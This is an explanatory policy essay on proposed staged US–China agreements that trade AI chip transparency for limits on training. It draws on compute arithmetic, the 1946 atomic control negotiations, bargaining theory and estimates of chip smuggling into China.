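# Staged AI bargains that trade transparency for limits on capability

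## Why neither side wants to move first

A staged AI bargain is a proposed international agreement in which two rival states take turns making concessions over artificial intelligence. In some steps, a state gives its rival information, such as a list of where it keeps its AI chips. In others, it gives up capability, for example by capping the size of the AI systems its companies may build. In practice the two states are the United States, whose developers lead the field, and China, whose developers are close behind.

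No such agreement exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition against building AI far beyond human ability. They concede that the political will for it is missing. They fear the AI itself, but a government could want a bargain for other reasons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that major powers increasingly regard the most capable AI as a national security priority, which could lead to an arms race.

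### Chips, operations and time

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Engineers set up an automated process, called training, that adjusts the weights bit by bit until the model performs well. Running the finished model, for example to answer questions or write software, is called inference.

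Training and inference both require enormous amounts of arithmetic, and compute is the general word for the capacity to do it. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. This is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second. AI chips vary a good deal in speed, so proposals count them in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's computing power against that of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one.

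The relation between chips and time is simple. Let C be the size of the run in FLOP, N the number of chips, p the operations that each chip can perform per second, and u the utilisation, meaning the share of that top speed which the chips reach in practice. The run then takes

T = C / (N × p × u)

seconds. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, and assume round values of 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip and 40% for utilisation. Together the chips deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips alone cost roughly $3.1 billion.

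A negotiator can use the same formula to estimate how much cheating a hidden stock of chips would allow. On the same assumptions, 10,000 undeclared H100s would need about 289 days for the 10^26 FLOP run, and 16 would need nearly 500 years. Smaller models take far less computation to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which 2,000 H100s could do in 58 days.

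Most proposals focus on chips because anyone can copy the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Chips are physical objects, and advanced training needs thousands of them, usually in large data centres that are hard to conceal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that the supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, manufacturing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A state that controls the movement of chips can also deny them to a violator, which it cannot do with an idea that has already leaked.

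Counting chips still has weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce C, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this number falls threefold each year, so the hidden stock of 10,000 chips that needs 289 days to train a model now would need about 96 days to train an equally capable one a year later. A count of the chips within a state's borders can also miss capacity, because developers can rent data centres abroad.

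### What each state would be giving up

A transparency concession lets the other side learn something it could not reliably learn before, such as where chips are or how they are being used. In a capability restraint, a side gives up or delays AI capability, for example through a cap on training runs or a pause.

The same terms can be much worse for one state than for the other. If both accept a cap on training at the level the leading state has already reached, the trailing state can keep advancing until it catches up, and the leader loses its advantage. If both instead stop on the same day, the leader keeps its advantage and the trailing state remains behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Transparency also affects them unequally. A state with plenty of chips demonstrates its strength by disclosing a full list of them, but a state with too few reveals the size of its shortage to its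 rival.

So much depends on the size of the lead. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body of the American government, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has found a similar gap over a longer period. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Later in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Claude Opus 5.5, from the American developer Anthropic. The article adds that the gap could grow to nine months as Washington restricts the renting of chips abroad and American companies make it harder for rivals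 to train on their models' outputs (distillation).

Some accounts describe the gap as almost closed. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 used nearly those words because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. These figures need not contradict estimates of the lag in time, because several months of progress may add only a few points on a test where the top models score close together. The gap is wider on other tests, such as the Artificial Analysis index that Tom's Hardware cites, where the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese model 47.

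The lag in months is the more useful figure for a bargain over timing because it roughly indicates how long the leading state could pause before its rival caught up. Six to eight months is a fair reading of the 2026 evidence. But CAISI compared only models that developers had released, and neither government can be sure what the other's companies are holding back.

### The dispute over order

The leading state wants proof before it gives up any of its lead. If it slows down while the trailing state secretly continues, it may not discover the deception until its lead is gone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would reassure anyone, because each government will assume the other is hiding chips.

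Nobody in Washington seems to know how large a lead over China would be enough, which also makes it harder to move first. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China, since a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough. She got no clear answer and concluded that the implicit one was "the larger, the better". She thinks the worry is more psychological than technical, fed by misleading claims about Chinese strengths that have little to do with the most advanced models. If she is right, proof of Chinese compliance might not be enough either, because a government that cannot name the lead it needs can always ask for a larger one before it moves.

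The leading state may also be overestimating how much it would lose through restraint. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They save compute by learning from American models and reusing methods that American companies have already proven. The author estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Limits on American companies would give them less to follow, so the American lead would shrink but probably not disappear. The author concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. This seriously challenges the demand for proof first, but it rests on an estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on American work, which is hard to check. Leading Chinese developers deny that distillation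 accounts for their gains.

The trailing state has the opposite complaint. If transparency comes first, it opens its data centres to a stronger rival and gets nothing back until later, perhaps never. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which is sharpest where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. The Board writes about states in general and does not name China, but it seems reasonable to infer that the tradeoff applies there. American export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent capacity to Chinese firms. An honest declaration of every chip that Chinese developers use would show American officials which gaps to close next and give a hostile planner a list of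 sites.

The leading state has secrets to protect as well. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own treaty, and an inspector in an American data centre would be standing next to the most valuable models in the world. Better technology, such as hardware that reports what a chip is doing without exposing the model on it, might ease this fear on both sides. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that sophisticated versions would take a few years to build and put on enough of the world's chips, and some of the experts it cites think this cannot be done at all. The early stages would have to rely on cruder methods, such as self-reporting, which proves little, or human inspections that may reveal too much.

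### The American and Soviet proposals of 1946

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the same question of order in 1946, when only the Americans had the atomic bomb. That January, the UN General Assembly had created an Atomic Energy Commission and told it to work in "separate stages", each building the confidence needed for the next. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. His speech, Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), put control first. Countries would stop making bombs and begin disposing of existing ones only after the system was working effectively, with punishments for violators. He argued that a country about to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order for the Soviet Union. His draft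 convention would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require the signatories to destroy their stocks within three months, as the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening. Penalties would follow through national laws passed within six months, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) put first among the disagreements still open by 12 July whether to negotiate a ban by itself or only as part of a general system of control. The two sides still had not settled this the following February, when Gromyko protested that the American plan put off the ban "for an indefinite period of time" and served an American wish for monopoly, as recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947).

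Each government proposed the order that required less of it at the start. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs to destroy, wanted a ban first. The United States would have kept its bombs while the new authority began work. Atomic Archive's text lists among that authority's earliest purposes a complete account of the world's uranium and thorium, with free access for its staff. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors well before the United States gave up its first bomb. Gromyko told the UN Security Council that work on controls could and should continue after a ban, but he had little faith in them. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed meeting in July 1946 that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

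The 1946 negotiations are a good but imperfect parallel for AI. The delegates disagreed about the order of steps, but also about what kind of controls they needed and whether a great power could veto the punishment of a violator, so the episode cannot prove that a dispute over order is enough to prevent an agreement. It does suggest that agreeing to work in stages settles very little, because both governments were under the same instruction to do so and still disagreed about what belonged in the first stage.

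An AI bargain also leaves less time to act. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, which gave the United States some time to set up controls before it lost its advantage. An AI lead of six to eight months is much shorter than the few years that the best verification technology would take to develop. If the leading state restrains itself first and waits for that technology, it may have no lead left by the time it can check on its rival. If it insists on the technology first, AI development continues without restraint for years, and the trailing state has to prepare for inspections with no assurance that the restraint will ever come. Staged bargains attract interest mostly because they might avoid that choice, by dividing both kinds of concession into steps small enough that neither state loses much if the other cheats.

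## How dividing a bargain into steps changes the incentive to cheat

Economists explained why small steps might help long before anyone proposed a bargain over AI. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling imagined two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does too. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and since both can see this, neither wants to pay first. Schelling suggested splitting the payment. If each sends $10,000 at a time and waits for the other to match it, neither ever has more than $10,000 at risk. Someone who cheats at the start saves $10,000 but loses nearly a million dollars in contributions from the other person. Schelling also recommended minor deals as practice for major ones, because two rivals who keep a few small promises show each other that they understand the value of good faith.

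The psychologist Charles Osgood went further in the early 1960s, proposing a plan that needed no initial agreement. Under his plan, graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, one government announces a small concession, carries it out without waiting for a promise in return, and invites its rival to respond. If the rival does, larger concessions follow. If not, the first government is still strong enough to defend itself. This avoids the dispute over who goes first, but the state that begins has to find something it can give up safely, and a state with a lead of only six to eight months has few such options.

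### A condition for keeping the bargain

A simple condition gives a rough idea of how small a step has to be. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a state has reached a stage where it must give something up. If it complies, the agreement continues, which the state values at V. If it cheats, it makes a one-time gain of g. With probability q its rival finds out and the agreement collapses, leaving the state with P. Otherwise the rival notices nothing and the agreement continues. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the state values a future benefit compared with the same benefit today. Compliance is then worth δV, and cheating is worth g + δ[(1 − q)V + qP]. The state has no reason to cheat when

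g ≤ δ × q × (V − P)

The right-hand side is the loss a cheat should expect. If δ is 0.9 and V − P is 80, the largest safe step is 72 times the chance of detection. The table applies this to a restraint worth 90, divided into three stages.

| Stage | Chance of detection (q) | Largest safe step | Step required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 14.4 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 57.6 | 46 |

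The same restraint fails as a single step because the limit is only 72 even when detection is certain. It passes in three steps if something raises q, the chance of detection, between them. If q stayed at 0.2, dividing the restraint into seven steps of about 13 would also work, but seven steps would take longer than three, and time is scarce.

This is the argument for alternating transparency with restraint. A state first accepts only a small limit because its rival cannot yet see much. It then opens up a little, which makes its rival more likely to catch it cheating and so makes its next, larger promise believable. The condition applies to each state separately, and q for a state's promise is its rival's ability to see what it is doing. Transparency is therefore most useful when the state that offers it has also accepted a limit. If China admitted monitors without restricting its training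 runs, American officials would learn something, but the monitors would have no promise to check.

Neither government knows how much the other values the agreement, and one may have signed only to buy time. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses a partnership in which each side is unsure whether the other wants to cooperate, and the two jointly decide how much to put at stake. In the best outcomes, the stakes generally start small and grow. Partners who do not want to cooperate quickly reveal themselves, and two who do can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first. A research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, explains that starting small can induce a party that would not benefit from lasting cooperation to cheat early, while little is at stake. Its examples include treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals.

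The first step of a staged bargain can be too small. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had volunteers at the University of Wisconsin play two rounds of a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Players could take tokens for themselves or push them to their partner, who received three times as many. In some sessions a computer divided the stakes between the rounds at random, and in others the players proposed the division. Joint earnings were highest when about a third of the stakes, or slightly more, came in the first round. Players who proposed the division moved towards that split, and they gained more from it than players who were assigned it.

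If the first round is worth almost nothing, someone who plans to defect later loses little by cooperating to win trust, so cooperation conveys no information about their intentions. The one-third figure shouldn't be applied to governments, but the reasoning seems to hold for them, since a state that intends to cheat loses little by completing a trivial first stage. The need for a meaningful first stage conflicts somewhat with the compliance condition, which in the example allows only 14 of the 90 units at the start.

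### The last stage and other weak points

Schelling's donors lose nothing by keeping their final $10,000, because nothing comes after it. In the condition, V equals P at that point, and no step that requires any sacrifice is safe. If both sides expect cheating at the last stage, they also have nothing to lose by cheating at the stage before it, and so on back to the beginning. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, describe this unravelling in a series of contributions with a fixed end and no bonus for completion. An AI bargain therefore needs large benefits that continue after its last restraint takes effect. In the example, the third step of 46 is safe only if V − P is still at least 64 when the state takes it.

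Lockwood and Thomas mainly study what happens when neither player can take a concession back. Disarmament is one of their examples, because complex weapons may be difficult to rebuild. Irreversibility protects each side from backsliding, but it also prevents a betrayed player from retaliating by withdrawing its own concessions. That player can only refuse to make more. The players therefore cannot cooperate fully all at once, because they would have nothing left to withhold.

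They also find that cooperation may never be complete. In one example, each player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. Full cooperation is a level of 1, but the best path that both players will follow only approaches δ. If δ is 0.8, the first step reaches 0.4, the second adds 0.1, the third adds less than 0.06, and the total never passes 0.8. Near full cooperation, another joint step brings almost no net benefit, but a player still saves a substantial amount by holding back.

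The steps in this model shrink because the players gradually run out of future concessions to withhold. In Watson's model, the stakes grow as the partners learn about each other. Both problems would arise in an AI bargain, so theory does not settle whether its stages should get larger or smaller.

Lockwood and Thomas add that a little reversibility helps because it lets a player punish betrayal more severely. Restraint is easier to reverse than transparency. A government can restart a paused training programme, though without recovering the lost months, but it cannot make a rival forget where its data centres are. After a betrayal, a state that has shared information can only refuse to provide more, which is a good reason to release it in pieces.

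The value of continuing may also change between stages. If V − P falls from 80 to 60 before the third stage, the largest safe step drops to 43.2 and the step of 46 is no longer safe, even though the state has honestly completed the first two stages. Progress in AI could cause such a fall by making unrestricted development look more rewarding. It could also raise the value of continuing if new systems frightened both governents enough to make a collapse of the bargain look worse. Chisik (1998) models trade agreements in which countries specialise and invest in serving each other's markets as tariffs come down, so each round increases what they would lose by abandoning the agreement. An AI bargain would probably lack this advantage unless the two governments deliberately built it in, for example by tying access to chips to continued compliance.

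Smaller steps also make smaller violations possible. If the only penalty is to end the whole agreement, a rival may hesitate to impose it over a minor breach, so a state can cheat in increments too small to justify that penalty. Schelling proposed dividing the punishment as well. A donor's threat to cut off all foreign aid may not be believable, but a threat to cut a little for each small misuse of funds is. In a staged bargain, a state could similarly delay or reduce its next concession. This works only if each violation is small. If one hidden training run gave a state a decisive lead, its rival would have no effective penalty, however small the agreed steps were.

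### When transparency shifts power

So far, raising q has had no downside. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the downside of transparency is the main obstacle to arms control. An arms race, like war, is expensive, so both sides would do better to negotiate the same result without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could let inspectors in until its rival was satisfied, and they ask why states refuse to do so.

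In their model, one state may arm and the other watches it. In each period the watching state offers a division of whatever the two are disputing, or else starts a war or an arms race. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest secretly in weapons. Investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. A deal gives this state better terms in return for not arming. It will not cheat in secret if

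δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − P) − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring reveals an investment, S is what the two states jointly save by avoiding the punishment outcome, W is the value of being newly armed, and P is again the value after punishment. The formula has the same structure as the simpler condition. The expression in square brackets replaces q and is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the weapons appear or because the monitors notice first. S replaces V − P, and the right-hand side is the gain from cheating.

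Coe and Vaynman call the lowest τ that deters cheating the transparency requirement. But monitors may also learn things that would help their own government in a conflict, such as the weak points of a base. Above some level of transparency, called the security requirement, the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word. If unilateral intelligence falls short of the transparency requirement, a deal is possible only when the security requirement is higher than the transparency requirement. Coe and Vaynman get the same main results when they extend the model so that both states can arm.

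Transparency that one state gives to make its own promise believable can undermine the other state's promise. In the numerical example, suppose that what a state learns from monitoring its rival makes a collapse less harmful to it, so that its V − P falls from 80 to 40. At a detection chance of 0.8, its largest safe step drops from 57.6 to 28.8, and its promise of 46 at the third stage is no longer credible. If P rises above V, it has no reason to stay in the agreement.

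Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival sees a violation immediately and responds as it would have without a deal, so neither side is worse off for having tried. The simpler condition is stricter. It rejects the step of 90 even when detection is certain, because it assumes the cheat keeps g whether or not anyone notices. AI probably falls between these two cases. Monitors who spotted a forbidden 29-day training run after a week would stop it about a quarter of the way through, which would greatly reduce the gain, but a state that had paused its own development in the meantime would not recover the lost months.

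The severity of the trade-off depends on what monitors have to see and what else is kept nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and happens at a few large plants, while weapons work is small and quick and could be hidden at many military bases, so inspectors would need far more access to verify the second ban. Something similar probably applies to AI, where finding a large data centre is much easier than learning what its chips are doing. The trade-off should also be worse for a more closed society, where inspectors can discover more that is not already public.

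Chips also serve ordinary businesses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states may want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman mention that banning the civilian version as well would make inspection easier, but at the expense of those uses. Between the world wars, a ban on all mechanised vehicles would have spared inspectors from distinguishing military vehicles from civilian ones. A cap on every large training run, whatever its purpose, would also simplify inspection but would similarly restrict civilian uses.

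### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, and find the trade-off in all three. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure measures the importance of the cases, not how much arming the trade-off caused.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction concerned sites linked to Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces and the offices of a security service that both guarded him and concealed the weapons programmes. He had good reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that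 he was hiding weapons. The recordings of his meetings make this a strong case for the theory. However, Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to be permanent.

The interwar evidence comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same governments negotiated over different weapons. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it, so the British Admiralty expected that any "large excess would be readily detected". Armies and air forces were harder to limit without inspections, because conscription could quickly expand an army and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections could have worked, as the Allies had shown in Germany after the First World War, but Britain opposed them, and no limits on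 land or air forces followed. The Admiralty said that some stocks of war material were dangerously low and that the country was safe only while others did not know.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the similar SALT I talks, after satellites had made missiles easier to count. The change was clearest in the negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, which satellites could miss because they moved around on trucks. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet government refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections in their own factories either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile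 without revealing the design of others, and the two governments signed a treaty.

This suggests that better inspections can make a deal possible where none was before. But Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that openness would do little harm to Soviet power. The new inspections and the new attitude came at the same time, so the case cannot show how much the inspections achieved by themselves.

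Others give more weight to what governments want. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia do not share the American interest in a stable status quo. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* accepts that sharing information safely is a real problem, but holds that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before its enforcement is worth discussing, and at present they do not seem to be. Coe and Vaynman's theory partly answers Trachtenberg. It assumes two states with opposing interests, and if monitoring is good enough, it does not matter whether either wants to overturn the status quo, because even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it at less expense.

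Dividing a bargain into steps helps only if both sides expect to gain by avoiding an AI race. If one government believes winning the race is worth almost any sacrifice, that gain disappears, and neither small steps nor clever inspections will create it. The theory is more useful for governments that want a deal but cannot find a safe way to check it.

Coe and Vaynman suggest several conditions that make the trade-off easier. A trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, although the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows how that trust can break down. Better sensing from outside could replace some inspections, and open societies should reach agreements more easily with each other. Engineers are also working on ways to limit what monitors learn. An agreement does not need perfect visibility. The nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors wide access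 to reactors and enrichment plants but no regular access to military bases, and Coe and Vaynman argue that a more complete deal might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

The choice of early disclosures is especially delicate in a staged AI bargain. Suppose the trailing state loses 25 by revealing its chips and gains only 14 from the leading state's first restraint. It is 11 worse off until later stages make up the difference, and the loss is permanent if the leading state withdraws before then. The naval treaties suggest that it is safer to start with limits each side can already check without the other's help. A limit on building very large data centres would fit this approach better than a rule about what happens inside them.

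Later stages are harder. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when nobody else has any. Similarly, a hidden AI project matters more as the visible ones slow down. Each deeper restraint may therefore require more openness than the last, until the next one requires more than a state can safely allow. Smaller steps can help a bargain reach that point sooner or more safely, but not go beyond it.

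## Declaring chips and data centres

In a declaration of AI chips, a state formally reports the chips and data centres under its jurisdiction. Restrictive treaties often begin with inventories of this kind, and Scher and colleagues cite two as precedents. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty gave each other inventories of their large warships. START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, came with a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams. A chip declaration covers only which chips exist and where they are, so monitoring what they are doing is a separate and more intrusive concession.

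### What a state would report

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that counts chips in H100-equivalents. The usual conversion, explained in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. This leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, which both matter for running finished models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Two states could therefore declare the same total but differ considerably in what they can run, so a declaration should also name the type of chip.

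Under the MIRI draft, a state must declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. (These times assume that each chip does 2.5 times as much useful work per second as in the examples above.) Few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues admit that even a limit of 16 will be hard to enforce and may have to fall to eight.

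The declaration is a register listing the location, type and quantity of the chips in each cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The draft does not include the owner or the power supply. Both seem worth adding, because inspectors could compare an owner's name with sales records and check the power supply from outside.

Each state has 120 days to submit its register to a technical body that the treaty creates, and must update it at least every 90 days. The state must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the body has to approve the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the body certifies that they have been destroyed, which stops a state from reporting chips as scrap and keeping them.

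An appendix to the draft sets out a plan to find and consolidate the largest clusters first. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, under monitoring, while those below 1,000 would move into larger facilities. The table gives the timetable and the authors' estimates of how fast each size of cluster could reach the training ban's threshold and how easily other states could find it.

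| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | How easily others can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Easily |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Hard below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Hard |

Large clusters also hold the vast majority of chips, so most of the stock would be registered within days. But a state gains time to hide chips in places that nobody will search until later. The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to avoid the rules, but a state that intends to cheat will ignore this. Small sites matter more once large training runs are illegal. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. They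 would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres.

Chips that developers rent abroad would appear in declarations only if the host country made one too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies should share limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing jobs, which would help fill this gap.

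### The chip balance

A rival can test whether the register is complete with some simple bookkeeping:

undeclared chips = produced + imported − exported − retired − declared

Every term is in H100-equivalents, and imports include smuggled chips. Suppose the rival uses the first four terms to estimate that a state has 3.0 million chips, with an uncertainty of 10%, and the state declares 2.9 million. The best estimate of the undeclared stock is 100,000, but the uncertainty is 300,000, so the true number could be anything from zero to 400,000. The state may be honest, or it may be hiding 300,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days. To distinguish a gap of 100,000 from estimation error, the rival would need to know the stock to within about 3%.

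It helps to see where the uncertainty comes from. The following breakdown is invented, and assumes that the state exports nothing.

| Part of the estimate | H100-equivalents | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Made at home | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Imported legally | 1,400,000 | 70,000 |
| Smuggled in | 700,000 | 270,000 |
| Retired | −100,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 3,000,000 | about 300,000 |

If the errors are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest error has the most effect. Perfect records from every domestic factory would only reduce the total uncertainty to about 280,000, while halving the error on smuggled chips would reduce it to about 184,000.

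A 5% margin of error is optimistic for an outsider's estimate of total chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction in April 2026 to how its database handled chips owned by Oracle, an American cloud company. The mistake alone had inflated the estimated total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5%.

### How many chips China has

For China, the uncertainty is far larger than in the example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

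Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false or failed cases and for undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the amount each sells. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although the two methods share some evidence.

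The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If all 282,000 of the alleged chips had reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000 smuggled chips, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million.

Other estimates differ widely. Epoch cites a ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis now believes restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. Tom's Hardware calculates that this would be 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, which are newer and faster than H100s, and more if they were older models. SemiAnalysis has not published its own count. Nvidia dismisses the problem, and a spokesperson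 quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put diversion at less than half of one percent, but that figure came from recent court cases and so excludes undetected smuggling.

Epoch's figures imply that China acquired roughly another 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Domestic output has grown quickly since then. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who opposes new export controls, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The column does not convert these into H100-equivalents, so they cannot be added directly to the balance. At the 2026 rate, Huawei would ship about 280,000 chips between the register's 90-day updates. The MIRI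 draft tries to address this by also monitoring chip factories, so that new chips are registered as they are made.

The Chinese government may not know how many AI chips are in the country. Epoch notes that selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and many small vendors do so. China could therefore submit an incomplete declaration in good faith, which would make it harder for American officials to tell whether an omission was deliberate.

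### Testing the register

Sales records are the obvious starting point for declaring chips. Belfield proposes a registry in which each advanced chip has a unique identity and every seller reports its transfers. Reports from just six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible for it. But Belfield designed the registry for the United States and its allies, and it would not cover chips that Huawei sells in China. To track those, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese sales records. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check a sample of the records rather than all of them, which a government might find easier to accept.

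Customs data offer a check that does not depend on any one government, because both the exporting and the importing country should record a shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling but does not prove it. Customs records can also be too poor to use. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a study by the American nonprofit C4ADS, which found high-value shipments with no recorded weight or freight charge and suspiciously round import values.

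Electricity use is harder to disguise. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and waste heat of large sites, and Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to places such as aluminium smelters, where heavy power use could hide a data centre. Power needs can also expose a false buyer. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes how OBON, a Bangkok company, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for use in Thailand. American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space needed to run them. Nvidia replied that a young company's plans for growth are not a warning sign.

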